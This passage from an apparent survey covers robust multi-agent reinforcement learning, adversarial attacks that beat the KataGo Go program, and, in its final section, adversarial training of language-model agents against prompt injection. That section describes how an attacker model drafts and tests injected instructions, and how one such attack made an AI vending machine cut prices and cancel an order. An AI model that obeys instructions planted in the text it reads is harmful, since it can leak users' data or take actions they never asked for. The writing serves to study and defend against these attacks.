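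The outcome also depends on how the learning program divides the team's value between the agents. In environment I, moving 0.2 from each of agent 2's values to each of agent 1's leaves all the team values unchanged. But both agents then prefer action 1, and the team gets its guaranteed 0.7. The shared reward gives no basis for choosing between the two divisions.

Qu and colleagues instead give all the agents the same worst case. They take the joint action with the highest guaranteed value, find the environment where that action does worst, and use each agent's values from that environment. They prove that the agents' separate choices then match the team's robust choice.

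The proof relies on a rectangular uncertainty set, in which one environment can combine the worst transitions for all joint actions. The example's set of two environments is not rectangular, and the construction fails on it. When both agents take action 1, the two environments are equally bad. If both agents use their values from environment I, they choose actions 2 and 1, and if both use environment II, they choose actions 1 and 2, which guarantees only 0.4. Qu and colleagues get the right answer for this example by taking one agent's values from each environment, which their theorem does not cover.

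A rectangular version of the set would include an environment in which the four joint actions are worth 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. Agent 1 should then copy agent 2, so no fixed ranking of agent 1's actions is right, and neither VDN nor QMIX can represent the values exactly. The theorem assumes a suitable division exists. It also applies to one set of histories at a time, so it doesn't show that the same individual values will work in every situation.

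A further theorem gives the usual certificate for the team's robust value, but it applies to exact values, which neural networks only approximate.

### Tests in buildings and in StarCraft

Qu and colleagues trained robust versions of all three methods, using either contamination sets or total variation balls. They assumed a failure state worth zero, as in the theory of learning by interaction. With a contamination level of ρ, the training target for the team's value then becomes

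$$r+\gamma(1-\rho)\,Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf h',\mathbf a'),$$

where **h**′ and **a**′ are the next histories and joint action. Ordinary training uses the same target without the factor 1 − ρ, so contamination training is just ordinary training with a lower discount factor. For example, if the agents originally plan about 288 steps ahead, a level of 0.1 reduces this to about ten. The total variation version makes a larger change and needs a second network to find the worst case.

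The first tests used SustainGym, a collection of energy simulators. The agents controlled a building's heating and cooling in five-minute steps over a day. They trained in one climate and season and were then tested in others. The table shows normalised returns averaged over five training runs.

| Shift and training | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| New season: ordinary | 0.877 | 0.895 | 0.816 |
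| New season: total variation | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.861 |
| New season: contamination | 0.869 | 0.911 | 0.825 |
| New season: group DRO | 0.624 | 0.499 | 0.508 |
| New season and climate: ordinary | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| New season and climate: total variation | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.733 |
| New season and climate: contamination | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.682 |
| New season and climate: group DRO | 0.624 | 0.383 | 0.520 |

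Total variation training had a higher average return than ordinary training in all six comparisons. The clearest gain was 43%, for VDN under the combined shift. For QMIX under the same shift, the gain of 0.042 was smaller than the standard error of either average. Qu and colleagues chose the radius by testing on two other climates, so the designer needs some examples of possible shifts.

They also tested VDN and QMIX with contamination sets in StarCraft, a combat game, on a map where three units fight five enemies. Random noise distorted the enemies' positions in each agent's observations. Small values of ρ raised the win rate considerably, but larger ones gave smaller gains and eventually made the agents too cautious. The noise violates the theory's assumption that the agents' combined observations reveal the true state, so the certificate does not cover this test.

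### Allocating chutes in a parcel warehouse

The group DRO method in the table did worse than ordinary training in five of the six comparisons. Liu, Iloglu and colleagues (2025) developed it at Amazon Robotics for a different problem, described in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping*. In a sorting warehouse, robots carry packages to chutes, each of which serves one destination at a time. If a destination has too few chutes, its packages go round again. This recirculation takes up robot time and lowers the number of packages sorted.

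Each destination is an agent that can request up to ten new chutes at each step. Its reward falls with each recirculated package and each chute it takes. The destinations compete for the same free chutes, so their preferred actions may not all be feasible together, and a central program selects the feasible combination with the highest total value.

The shift is in which destinations' packages arrive at which times. Liu and colleagues held the total daily volume constant. They divided four years of data into 21 groups by week of the year and used group DRO to guard against any mixture of these groups. At each step, the method trains on the group with the lowest expected immediate reward. The worst group can therefore change from one step to the next, although a real day's arrivals may follow a single pattern. The method can also miss a group that does little immediate harm but causes a backlog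 later.

Simulating all 21 groups at each step took about 924 hours of training on a 64-processor machine. Liu and colleagues avoided most of this by training another network to predict the worst group. They compared the options in a small simulation with 10 chutes, 20 destinations and 9 groups.

| Training | Share of packages recirculated |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.16% |
| Robust method, with groups drawn at random | 1.56% |
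| Robust method, with predicted worst group | 0.56% |
| Robust method, with every group checked | 0.55% |
| Separate policy for each group | 0.53% |

The predictor did almost as well as checking every group, in about a tenth of the time. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from seeking out the worst group, since drawing groups at random helped much less.

In the large simulation, with 187 chutes and 120 destinations, the robust policy reduced the recirculation rate by an average of 80%, raised throughput by 5.6%, and cut the number of recirculated packages by 34%. The baseline was an ordinary multi-agent policy trained only on the fourth year's data, while the robust policy trained on all 21 groups, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of worst-case training from that of more varied data. The tests used new samples from those same 21 groups.

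Liu and colleagues report that the robust policy also did well on some arrival patterns outside the uncertainty set. But in the building tests, the same approach often failed in new climates and seasons.

### Why adversaries sabotage cooperative training

A designer may also want a team member to work well with unfamiliar partners. In a zero-sum game, training against an adversary can help, because an opponent that lowers the learner's reward raises its own. But if the players share a reward, the adversary can refuse to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* illustrates this with a game in which the learner chooses A or B, its partner chooses C, D or E, and both receive the payoff shown.

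| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary that minimises the learner's reward always plays E. The learner then gets −1 whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer any action over another and learns nothing. Security strategies have the same problem, because every strategy has a worst case of −1. The paper calls playing E self-sabotage because it also ruins the adversary's own reward.

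The remedy is to require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy the learner could follow. C is a best response to A, and D is a best response to B, but E is never a best response, so the adversary can't play it. If the learner always plays A, the adversary can still choose D and hold the learner to 0, but the learner can now improve by playing B more often. If it plays A with probability p, it gets p against C and 1 − p against D. The lower of these is highest at p = 1/2, so the learner mixes A and B equally and is guaranteed 0.5 against every rational partner.

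In zero-sum games, the requirement changes nothing, because the opponent that hurts the learner most is already playing its best response to the learner.

### Rational policy gradient

It would be difficult to check directly whether a neural network is a best response to some partner, so rational policy gradient gives the adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary is trained only to earn a high reward with its manipulator, in a separate copy of the game. The manipulator chooses its behaviour so that the adversary learns behaviour that will lower the learner's reward. If the learner always plays A, for example, the manipulator plays B, and the adversary learns D.

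Let φ be the adversary's weights and μ the manipulator's. A training round has two main updates:

$$\varphi'=\varphi+\alpha\nabla_{\varphi}U(\varphi,\mu),\qquad \mu\leftarrow\mu-\beta\nabla_{\mu}U_{\text{learner}}(\varphi'),$$

where U is the reward that the adversary and manipulator earn together, U_learner is the learner's reward with the updated adversary, and α and β are step sizes. The manipulator can affect the learner only through φ′, so its update has to follow how a change in μ would alter the adversary's next learning step. After training, the developer discards the manipulator.

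This procedure has not been proven to produce a rational adversary, and calculating gradients through another agent's learning takes a lot of computation. In the experiments, adding manipulators to a method that trains two policies together made it about three times slower.

That method, adversarial diversity, is meant to find different ways of playing a game. It trains each policy to score well with a copy of itself and badly with other policies, a pairing called cross-play. In a small Overcooked kitchen, the original method scored 240 with copies and 1.25 in cross-play, while an earlier attempt to prevent sabotage scored 220 and 2. In cross-play, the cooks stood in front of the plate dispenser and blocked each other, which made their policies look very different. With manipulators, the score was 240 both with copies and in cross-play, because the kitchen offers little real variety and rational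 cooks had no reason to fail together.

The researchers then paired policies from different methods and training runs. In a kitchen where one cook must pass onions to the other, policies trained with copies of themselves often scored close to zero with unfamiliar partners. Policies trained with manipulators did almost perfectly with any partner when they were the cook receiving the onions. In two more complicated kitchens, manipulator-trained policies did much better with policies from other runs of their own method than self-trained policies did with each other.

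A rational adversary can also expose weaknesses in a finished policy. One policy scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with an adversary that the method found. The policy had learned a convention in which both cooks move clockwise around each other, and the adversary moved anticlockwise. Moving anticlockwise is also reasonable, so a real partner might well do it.

### What the rationality requirement leaves out

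The guarantee of 0.5 in the matrix game does not apply to a partner that plays E. Real partners may behave similarly because of a broken motor, a software fault or an attack. In one of the experiments, two agents collect coins and earn a reward when they meet with coins of the same colour. The table shows the average reward of fixed policies against three kinds of trained attack. The third attack searches for a rational partner with whom the victim does badly but another policy would do well.

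| How the policy trained | Any adversary | Rational adversary | Rational adversary seeking a large shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with a manipulator | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Shortfall-based training with a manipulator | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Diversity training with a manipulator | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

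Every policy scores zero against an unrestricted adversary, which collects no coins. No training method could prevent this, because the reward requires both players to cooperate. But the table also shows weaknesses that training could fix. Diversity training, which gave the good results in Overcooked, left a large weakness of this kind that the simpler rational attack missed.

In larger teams, the remaining members can often do something useful without a faulty teammate, but it is hard to tell which teammate has failed.

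### Teammates that may be compromised

In a Byzantine failure, part of a system can behave arbitrarily and the other parts do not know which part it is. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to cooperative teams. At the start of each episode, every agent is randomly assigned a hidden type, either cooperative or compromised. An adversary chooses a compromised agent's actions to minimise the team's reward.

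The cooperative agents infer each teammate's type from its behaviour. Suppose a warehouse robot initially gives a teammate a 10% chance of being compromised. A healthy robot blocks the aisle 5% of the time, and a compromised one 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the robot should raise its estimate to 57% after seeing the teammate block the aisle once, and to 94% after seeing it a second time. It can then stop relying on that teammate while continuing to cooperate with the others.

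At each point, the team's policy π solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(s)\Big],$$

where θ lists the agents' types, H is the observed history, π̂ is the adversary's policy and V_θ(s) is the team's expected return from state s. This is an *ex interim* equilibrium, in which agents act on their current beliefs. An *ex ante* equilibrium uses the initial probabilities p(θ) instead. Li and colleagues argue that earlier robust methods effectively did this, so their agents had to compromise between trusting everyone and suspecting everyone.

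They prove that both kinds of equilibrium exist when the sets of states, observations and actions are finite, though the agents may have to randomise. They also prove that, as time goes to infinity, the *ex interim* policy does at least as well as the *ex ante* one against the worst adversary. This second proof relies on the agents' beliefs converging to the true types, which requires compromised agents to behave differently from healthy ones. If an adversary behaves normally until a critical moment, the team has no evidence of it before then, and a real task may end before the team has gathered enough.

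In practice, each agent uses a neural network to estimate its beliefs, because it does not know the others' policies. The network learns from training episodes in which the true types are known. Li and colleagues assume a single attacker, who controls one agent in each episode and cannot switch to another. Their model therefore leaves out failures that spread from agent to agent.

They tested the method on a two-agent matrix game, a four-player food-gathering game and a StarCraft battle of four units against three. After training each team, they trained new adversaries to control each member in turn. The team's rewards were close to the highest they considered achievable under attack, and about the same as those of an ideal version that knew the true types. In the matrix game, which Han and colleagues also used to study false observations, that maximum is 50, the expected reward from choosing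 actions by coin flip.

In one StarCraft episode, two damaged units on a team without beliefs saw the compromised unit advance, took this as help arriving, and retreated. This left a weaker unit exposed, and the enemy destroyed it. Teams with beliefs learned to concentrate their fire and protect damaged units. Across several kinds of attack and random failure, their average reward was about 6% higher than the baselines' in the first two tasks and 25% higher in StarCraft.

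The agents also held up well when an attacker distorted their observations, although they had not trained for this. Li and colleagues explain that false observations do harm only by changing an agent's actions, so protection against bad actions should also help against bad observations.

### Whether robustness carries over

Several of the same researchers later cast doubt on that explanation. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested teams on 18 simulated tasks involving robotic hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. They trained 3,060 teams using different algorithms, settings and random seeds, then tested each one under 27 conditions, for a total of 82,620 experiments.

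One condition had no disturbance, and the other 26 tested each of 13 disturbances for robustness and resilience. Robustness is the team's return while the disturbance continues, and resilience is its return after the disturbance stops, starting from whatever state the disturbance has left the team in. A drone swarm might fly steadily in constant wind but be unable to recover from a collision, or the reverse.

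Six disturbances affected observations, six affected actions and one changed the environment's physical properties. Teams that coped well with one category did not reliably cope well with the others. Success against small disturbances to all agents also did not predict success against a large disturbance to one agent. Performance without any disturbance predicted robustness well under mild disturbances, but much less well under severe ones.

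These teams had no robust training, so the correlations don't directly show whether protection learned against one disturbance transfers to another. But Li and colleagues cite the Bayesian method as a case where it doesn't, describing the policies as still vulnerable to disturbed observations. The earlier paper measured an advantage over other methods, which a method can have even if it loses much of its reward.

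The choice of algorithm affected which disturbances a team could handle. MADDPG, which adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training, was more robust to disturbed actions. MAPPO and HAPPO, whose policies become more predictable during training, were more robust to disturbed observations.

### How much tuning matters

Li and colleagues also varied 15 training settings, such as learning rates and network size. In 9 of the 18 tasks, these settings had a stronger effect than the choice of algorithm. Using the best settings for each task raised performance without disturbances by an average of 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. The same settings raised the robustness of ERNIE, an existing robust training method, by 66%.

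Some of the best settings go against common practice. Making all agents share one network, as many developers do, often reduced performance, especially when the agents had different roles. Two standard techniques for stabilising training also lowered average results. Performance improved when the network that estimates returns had a higher learning rate than the one that chooses actions.

The measured gains are probably somewhat too high. One of the settings, early stopping, saves the version of a team with the best combined score for performance, robustness and resilience, the same measures Li and colleagues report. They also used these scores to choose the settings for each task. Picking the highest of many noisy results tends to overstate how well the chosen team would do in a new test.

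Even so, tuning can produce gains as large as those reported for some robust methods, so a fair comparison requires tuning the ordinary baseline as carefully as the robust method. This matters for the contamination training that Qu and colleagues used in StarCraft, because it changes the training target only by lowering the discount factor. The discount factor is one of the 15 settings in the study, and its best value varied by task.

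## Go programs against opponents that adapt

In a cooperative game, no training can protect an agent from a partner that refuses to help. This problem doesn't arise in the board game Go, where two players compete to surround more territory by taking turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to the group.

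Go gives a defender several advantages. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, so it cannot distort the program's input. Only the opponent's behaviour can shift, because the rules are the same in training and in use. Go is also a two-player zero-sum game, which means that an exact Nash strategy would win at least half its games on average against any opponent if the players swap colours between games. The best programs are far stronger than any human, so a general lack of skill cannot explain their failures.

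These programs learn mainly by playing against copies of themselves, which is called self-play. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether a real program had come close to one.

### An attacker that plays badly and wins

The researchers chose KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. Search effort is measured in visits, and more visits per move make KataGo stronger. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

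The attacker is a separate network that trains by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trains only on its own moves, so it learns to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looks ahead, it runs KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it has no access to the network's weights. It starts against early, weak versions and moves on to stronger ones as its win rate rises.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, but this worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. Wang and colleagues then blocked such passes and trained a new attacker, which found what they call the cyclic attack. The attacker lets KataGo form a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often drops only one move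 before the capture.

This attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. A perfect player would have lost no more than half, so KataGo's loss rate was at least 47 percentage points higher than a perfect player's. Even with 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

The attacker is a poor player that loses to most amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. So it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, and people can learn to do the same. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. According to a forum thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a player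 ranked 5 kyu, an intermediate amateur, has reportedly succeeded too.

### Measuring robustness by the attacker's compute

Perfect play is out of reach in Go, so researchers need a weaker standard for a robust program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, propose one based on what an attack costs. Let 𝒯 be the training methods open to an attacker, c(T) the compute that method T uses, and w(T, π) the resulting attacker's win rate against the program π. The program's training-compute robustness at level p is

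$$C_p(\pi)=\min\{\,c(T)\;:\;T\in\mathcal T,\;\;w(T,\pi)\ge 1-p\,\},$$

where the attacker may use no more compute per move than the program does.

Every successful attack gives an upper bound on this number. The cyclic attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one V100 processor running for a day). Wang and colleagues estimated this at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later estimated 10%. For p = 0.5, the number can't exceed the compute used to train the program itself, because a copy of the program would win half the games. Proving a lower bound is intractable because it would require ruling out every possible training method.

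Tseng and colleagues added two other standards. A program is human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not consistently get a much better result by taking over at well-chosen moments. Inference-compute robustness is how quickly extra search lets the program overcome an attack. They then tested three defences.

### Training on chosen positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from hand-written positions with a cyclic attack under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker's win rate fell to zero.

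Tseng and colleagues then retuned the attacker against the December 2023 network, which had been trained this way for a year. The attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 91% with the network at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which they estimate it becomes superhuman. The retuned attacker builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. They suspect that the training had blocked many versions of the attack but left a narrow one that still worked.

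They also trained a second attacker, starting from an early version of the original that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy. It discovered a different exploit, the gift attack, and also won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo, apparently planning to take one stone back, lets the attacker capture two that a human defender would not offer. But the rules forbid the recapture because it would recreate an earlier board position. The attacker then uses the captured stones' space to save a large group that should have died. KataGo had trained under the rule against repeating positions, and it gains nothing from the gift even without that rule.

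KataGo's developers added positions from both new attacks to the training data. By May 2024, the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the retuned cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then used 293 GPU-days to retune an older cyclic attacker, less than 1% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network. The new version builds a larger ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

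### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Training on chosen positions covers only the attacks that somebody has already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the search. Starting from the undefended KataGo of June 2022, they ran nine rounds, each in two stages:

1. Defence: the defender trains on a mixture of 82% self-play and 18% games against the latest attacker, until its win rate stops improving.
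2. Attack: the attacker trains against the improved defender.

With at least 16 visits per move, each defender could usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. Its training data still contained games from every previous round, so it did not forget old attacks.

But the ninth defender had not yet trained against the attacker that was trained to beat it, and that attacker won 42% of games even when the defender used 65,536 visits. A tenth round would probably have taught the defender to beat this attacker too, as each earlier round had done with earlier attackers, but those results give no reason to expect the next attacker to fail.

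Tseng and colleagues also tested the ninth defender against an early version of the original attacker that they trained further without access to any of the intermediate defenders. This training used less than 5% of the defender's training compute, and the resulting attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits. It leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture while it surrounds a large ring of the defender's stones, then threatens to split the ring at a weak link. When the defender protects the link, it fills the ring's last liberty and loses the whole ring, which it could have saved by capturing one of the exposed stones.

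Humans find all variations of the cyclic attack about equally easy to stop. For example, the defender can usually capture the small group inside the ring first. The trained defenders learned to stop particular versions of the attack but did not learn this general solution.

### A network without convolutions

KataGo and similar programs have traditionally used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. A ring of stones can stretch across much of the board, so a convolutional network might evaluate each part correctly and still fail to detect that the parts form one endangered group. A vision transformer can compare distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. It won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it is superhuman at 65,536 visits.

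The original attacker, which had never played against this network, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After retuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. So the weakness does not require convolution, although convolution might make it worse.

The weakness also appeared on small boards, which counts against the objection that a transformer with only 16 layers may be too shallow to follow a ring around a large board. In one 11 × 11 position that Black should win, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9% at 512 visits. Moving one stone to break the ring reduced that estimate to 1.7%. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem.

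Combining convolutional and transformer blocks gave a more encouraging result. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues replaced three of ten convolutional blocks with transformer blocks and trained both versions on human games. On 24 recorded games from the cyclic attacker, the estimated probability of a successful attack was 70% for the all-convolutional network and 24% for the mixed one. But the attack was fixed, and KataGo's history shows that a program can easily improve against a fixed attack and still lose to a retuned one.

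KataGo has since moved to transformers as well. According to the update log of its public training run, the developers uploaded the first transformer networks in August 2026 and began using them for self-play. In the log, they describe these networks as stronger and more efficient but list no tests against cyclic attacks. Wang, Tseng and their colleagues used networks from June 2022 to May 2024 in their experiments, so the win rates do not measure how vulnerable the current networks are.

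### What the defences gained

The table compares the attacks. The third column gives the attacker's total training compute as a share of the defender's. The last three columns give the attacker's win rate at different amounts of search by the defender. Dashes mark combinations with no listed figure.

| Defender | Attack | Compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
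| June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| December 2023, chosen positions | Retuned cyclic | 13% | 91% | 65% | 27% |
| December 2023, chosen positions | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| May 2024, chosen positions | Larger ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Ninth defender | Final attacker of the nine rounds | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Ninth defender | Outsider with exposed stones | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
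| Transformer | Retuned cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

The clearest effect of the nine rounds was to increase the compute needed for an attack. The final attacker used more than three times as many GPU-days as the original one and won far less often at 4,096 visits. The outsider needed little compute, but it almost never won at 4,096 visits. However, the ninth defender played slightly worse in ordinary games, losing 66% of them to the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits.

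Training on chosen positions lowered the attackers' win rates but barely changed how much compute they needed relative to the defender. The successful cyclic attacks took 9% to 13% of the defender's training compute, about the same as before the defence. The figure for the transformer was 467%, but this overstates its robustness, because the network had relatively little training and the figure includes the compute used to train the original attacker. Retuning that attacker took 409 GPU-days, less than training the transformer did.

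More search helped the defended programs against every attack, though by very different amounts. The gift attack and the outsider's attack became much less effective when the defenders used more than about 1,000 visits per move. These two attackers used 600 visits per move, but they and a similar third one still won 55% to 91% of games with only 64, so their own search does not explain their success against defenders using 512 visits. Against the strongest attackers, the defended programs needed more search to win than they needed to beat copies of themselves.

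The outsider's progress stalled late in training, but the original attacker had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts. Nobody can tell from the outsider's training curve whether it would have done the same with more training.

All the trained attackers also had unlimited games against a frozen target. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that keeps learning while under attack might be harder to exploit. But an attacker doesn't always need a copy of its target, since players have used the cyclic attack to beat several other programs, including the closed-source FineArt.

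### Why new attacks keep working

One explanation is that self-play offers too little variety. KataGo learns mostly from positions that its own style of play produces, and large rings are rare among them. The Overcooked cook in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* had a similar problem, because its only practice partner moved clockwise.

In a comment on the forum post *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer combines the lack of data with the convolution hypothesis. The network may estimate a group's liberties by passing counts from stone to neighbouring stone. This shortcut works in more than 99.9% of cases, so training rarely pushes the network towards a more complicated and more accurate method. The developer was over 70% confident that this was the main reason. The transformer experiment is evidence against the convolution hypothesis but not against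 the lack of data, since the transformer also learned from self-play and had no hand-written positions.

The defenders from the nine rounds played many games against cyclic attacks, yet small changes in the shape inside the ring were enough to beat them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the networks learn does not carry over smoothly from one variation to another. Wang and colleagues found a possible trace of this inside KataGo. Breaking a ring by changing one stone altered the activity of a few channels in layer 26, and adversarial training altered the same channels in a similar way.

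The experiments can't fully separate these explanations. Each attacker in the nine rounds started from the previous one, and all of them used some form of ring, so the defenders saw many examples but few different strategies. The gift attack involves no ring, so a fault in counting a ring's liberties cannot be the only explanation.

More varied attackers would test the first explanation directly, but attackers need a lot of compute. Over the nine rounds, they used 5,114 GPU-days, while the defenders used 282. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) searches for varied weaknesses in a simulated football game. It divides the pitch into 160 areas and, for each area, keeps the situation in which the tested team falls furthest behind what a reference team would achieve. The method therefore finds different weaknesses instead of refining one.

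### What a guarantee would require

If the ninth defender wins at least 95% of its games against each attacker it has played, it also wins at least 95% against an opponent that picks one of those attackers at random before each game, whatever the probabilities. Group DRO gives the same protection against changes in the mix of known groups. The defender's guarantee does not apply to new attackers.

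A guarantee against every opponent would also have to cover attackers that nobody has trained. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many to check, and even small boards are hard to solve. KataGo's developer considers 8 × 8 Go tentatively solved, but without a rigorous proof. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most 9 × 9 lines considered draws have remained stable since 2024, but that evaluations of some variations have changed a great deal.

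The convergence theorems for self-play apply to idealised versions of the process, so they don't guarantee that KataGo will hold up against an opponent that adapts. KataGo's network only approximates the value of each position, and it had trained too little on the positions that attackers steer it into. To use such a theorem, the developers would have to show that the finished program plays close to equilibrium in every position an opponent can reach, including those that wouldn't arise if both sides played well.

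## Adversarial training of language-model agents

Someone who attacks an agent built on a language model can write anything, unlike an attacker in Go. The agent carries out a user's request by calling tools, for example to search the web, read email or edit files, and the model reads the text these tools return alongside the user's instructions. Anyone who controls a web page or sends an email can therefore put instructions in front of the agent, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public competition in such attacks, and they list emails, documents and code repositories among the places where attackers can hide instructions. A successful attack might make the agent send private files to a stranger or delete a folder.

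In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and tries to override the developer's rules. A jailbreak is an attempt to get content that the model should refuse to produce, such as help with a crime.

The usual defence is to train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's and to give text from tools no authority at all. But the model still needs the information in that text. An agent that arranges a meeting has to rely on the calendar for free hours while disobeying any command planted in an invitation.

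### How GPT-Red trains

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. Its attacks must be ones a real outsider could carry out. In an indirect attack, it may change one tool response or a small set of unimportant files, but not the user's settings or the way a tool works. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text where the attack will go. It can also test a limited number of drafts on the model it is attacking.

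Each round of training has six steps:

1. The program picks a task, a defender model and a harmful goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
2. It picks the place for the planted text, for instance one search result.
3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender, revises them and submits one.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and GPT-Red earns nothing for those.
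5. The defender continues its task with the submitted attack in place.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward for ignoring the planted instructions and completing the original task. A defender rewarded only for avoiding the harmful goal could get the full reward by refusing to do anything. The two rewards are often not exact opposites, because a defender can resist the attack and still fail the task.

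OpenAI trained GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. Most of the tasks came from the ordinary training of those models, with a place added for planted text, so they covered browsing, email, coding and many other kinds of work.

### Why one defender was not enough

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. An attack that works on the only defender earns the full reward every time, so training does not push the attacker to find others. Wallace and colleagues also trained the attacker alone against a defender that did not learn. The attacker became good at beating that defender but did worse against others, and it was more likely to repeat one style.

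They therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different strengths. No single attack works on all of them, so the attacker has to probe each one for weaknesses. In a test with nine fixed defenders, they replayed the attacks found against each defender on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks. This is indirect evidence of variety, since attacks of the same style could also differ in how well they transfer. Their other evidence that the finished model's attacks are diverse comes from reading samples of them.

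GPT-Red then attacked GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues had run. It succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). Some of that advantage came from testing drafts on the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it couldn't test drafts and much better when it could. In a separate trial, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real machine. It got the machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

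### What the GPT-5.6 results show

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6 and tested the result in several ways.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the public competition | GPT-Red, trying drafts on GPT-5.6 | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Attacks, datasets and a task area kept out of training | GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 withstood over 50% in every group and up to 89% in the best |
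| Recorded attacks from the competition | People | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
| Direct prompt injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |

The second row looks much worse than the first because OpenAI deliberately made that test harder. It used the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks for training and kept the stronger half for testing. It also kept one dataset from each area of use out of training, along with all of agentic coding, in which the model works on software with many tools. The model withstood more than half of these attacks without having trained on them, which is evidence of some generalisation. But even in the best group, about one attack in nine succeeded. Some of those successes may be grading errors, since Wallace and colleagues say noise in the tests can keep any model from a perfect score.

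Most of these tests used GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a low success rate for GPT-Red is weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 would resist an attacker with different methods. The human attacks came from a different source, but they had been recorded against older models, and the people who wrote them could not revise them when they failed.

The competition copy comes closest to an adaptive test, because GPT-Red could revise its draft based on GPT-5.6's responses. However, GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. The retuned attackers in Go showed that further training against a new version can make a failed attack work again. The corresponding test would be to continue GPT-Red's training against the finished GPT-5.6 and then repeat the measurement.

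### Later models and repeated attempts

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), an August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 system card listed success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, the model's three versions. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the next model withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. The attack success rate therefore fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra also withstood 99.99% of direct attacks.

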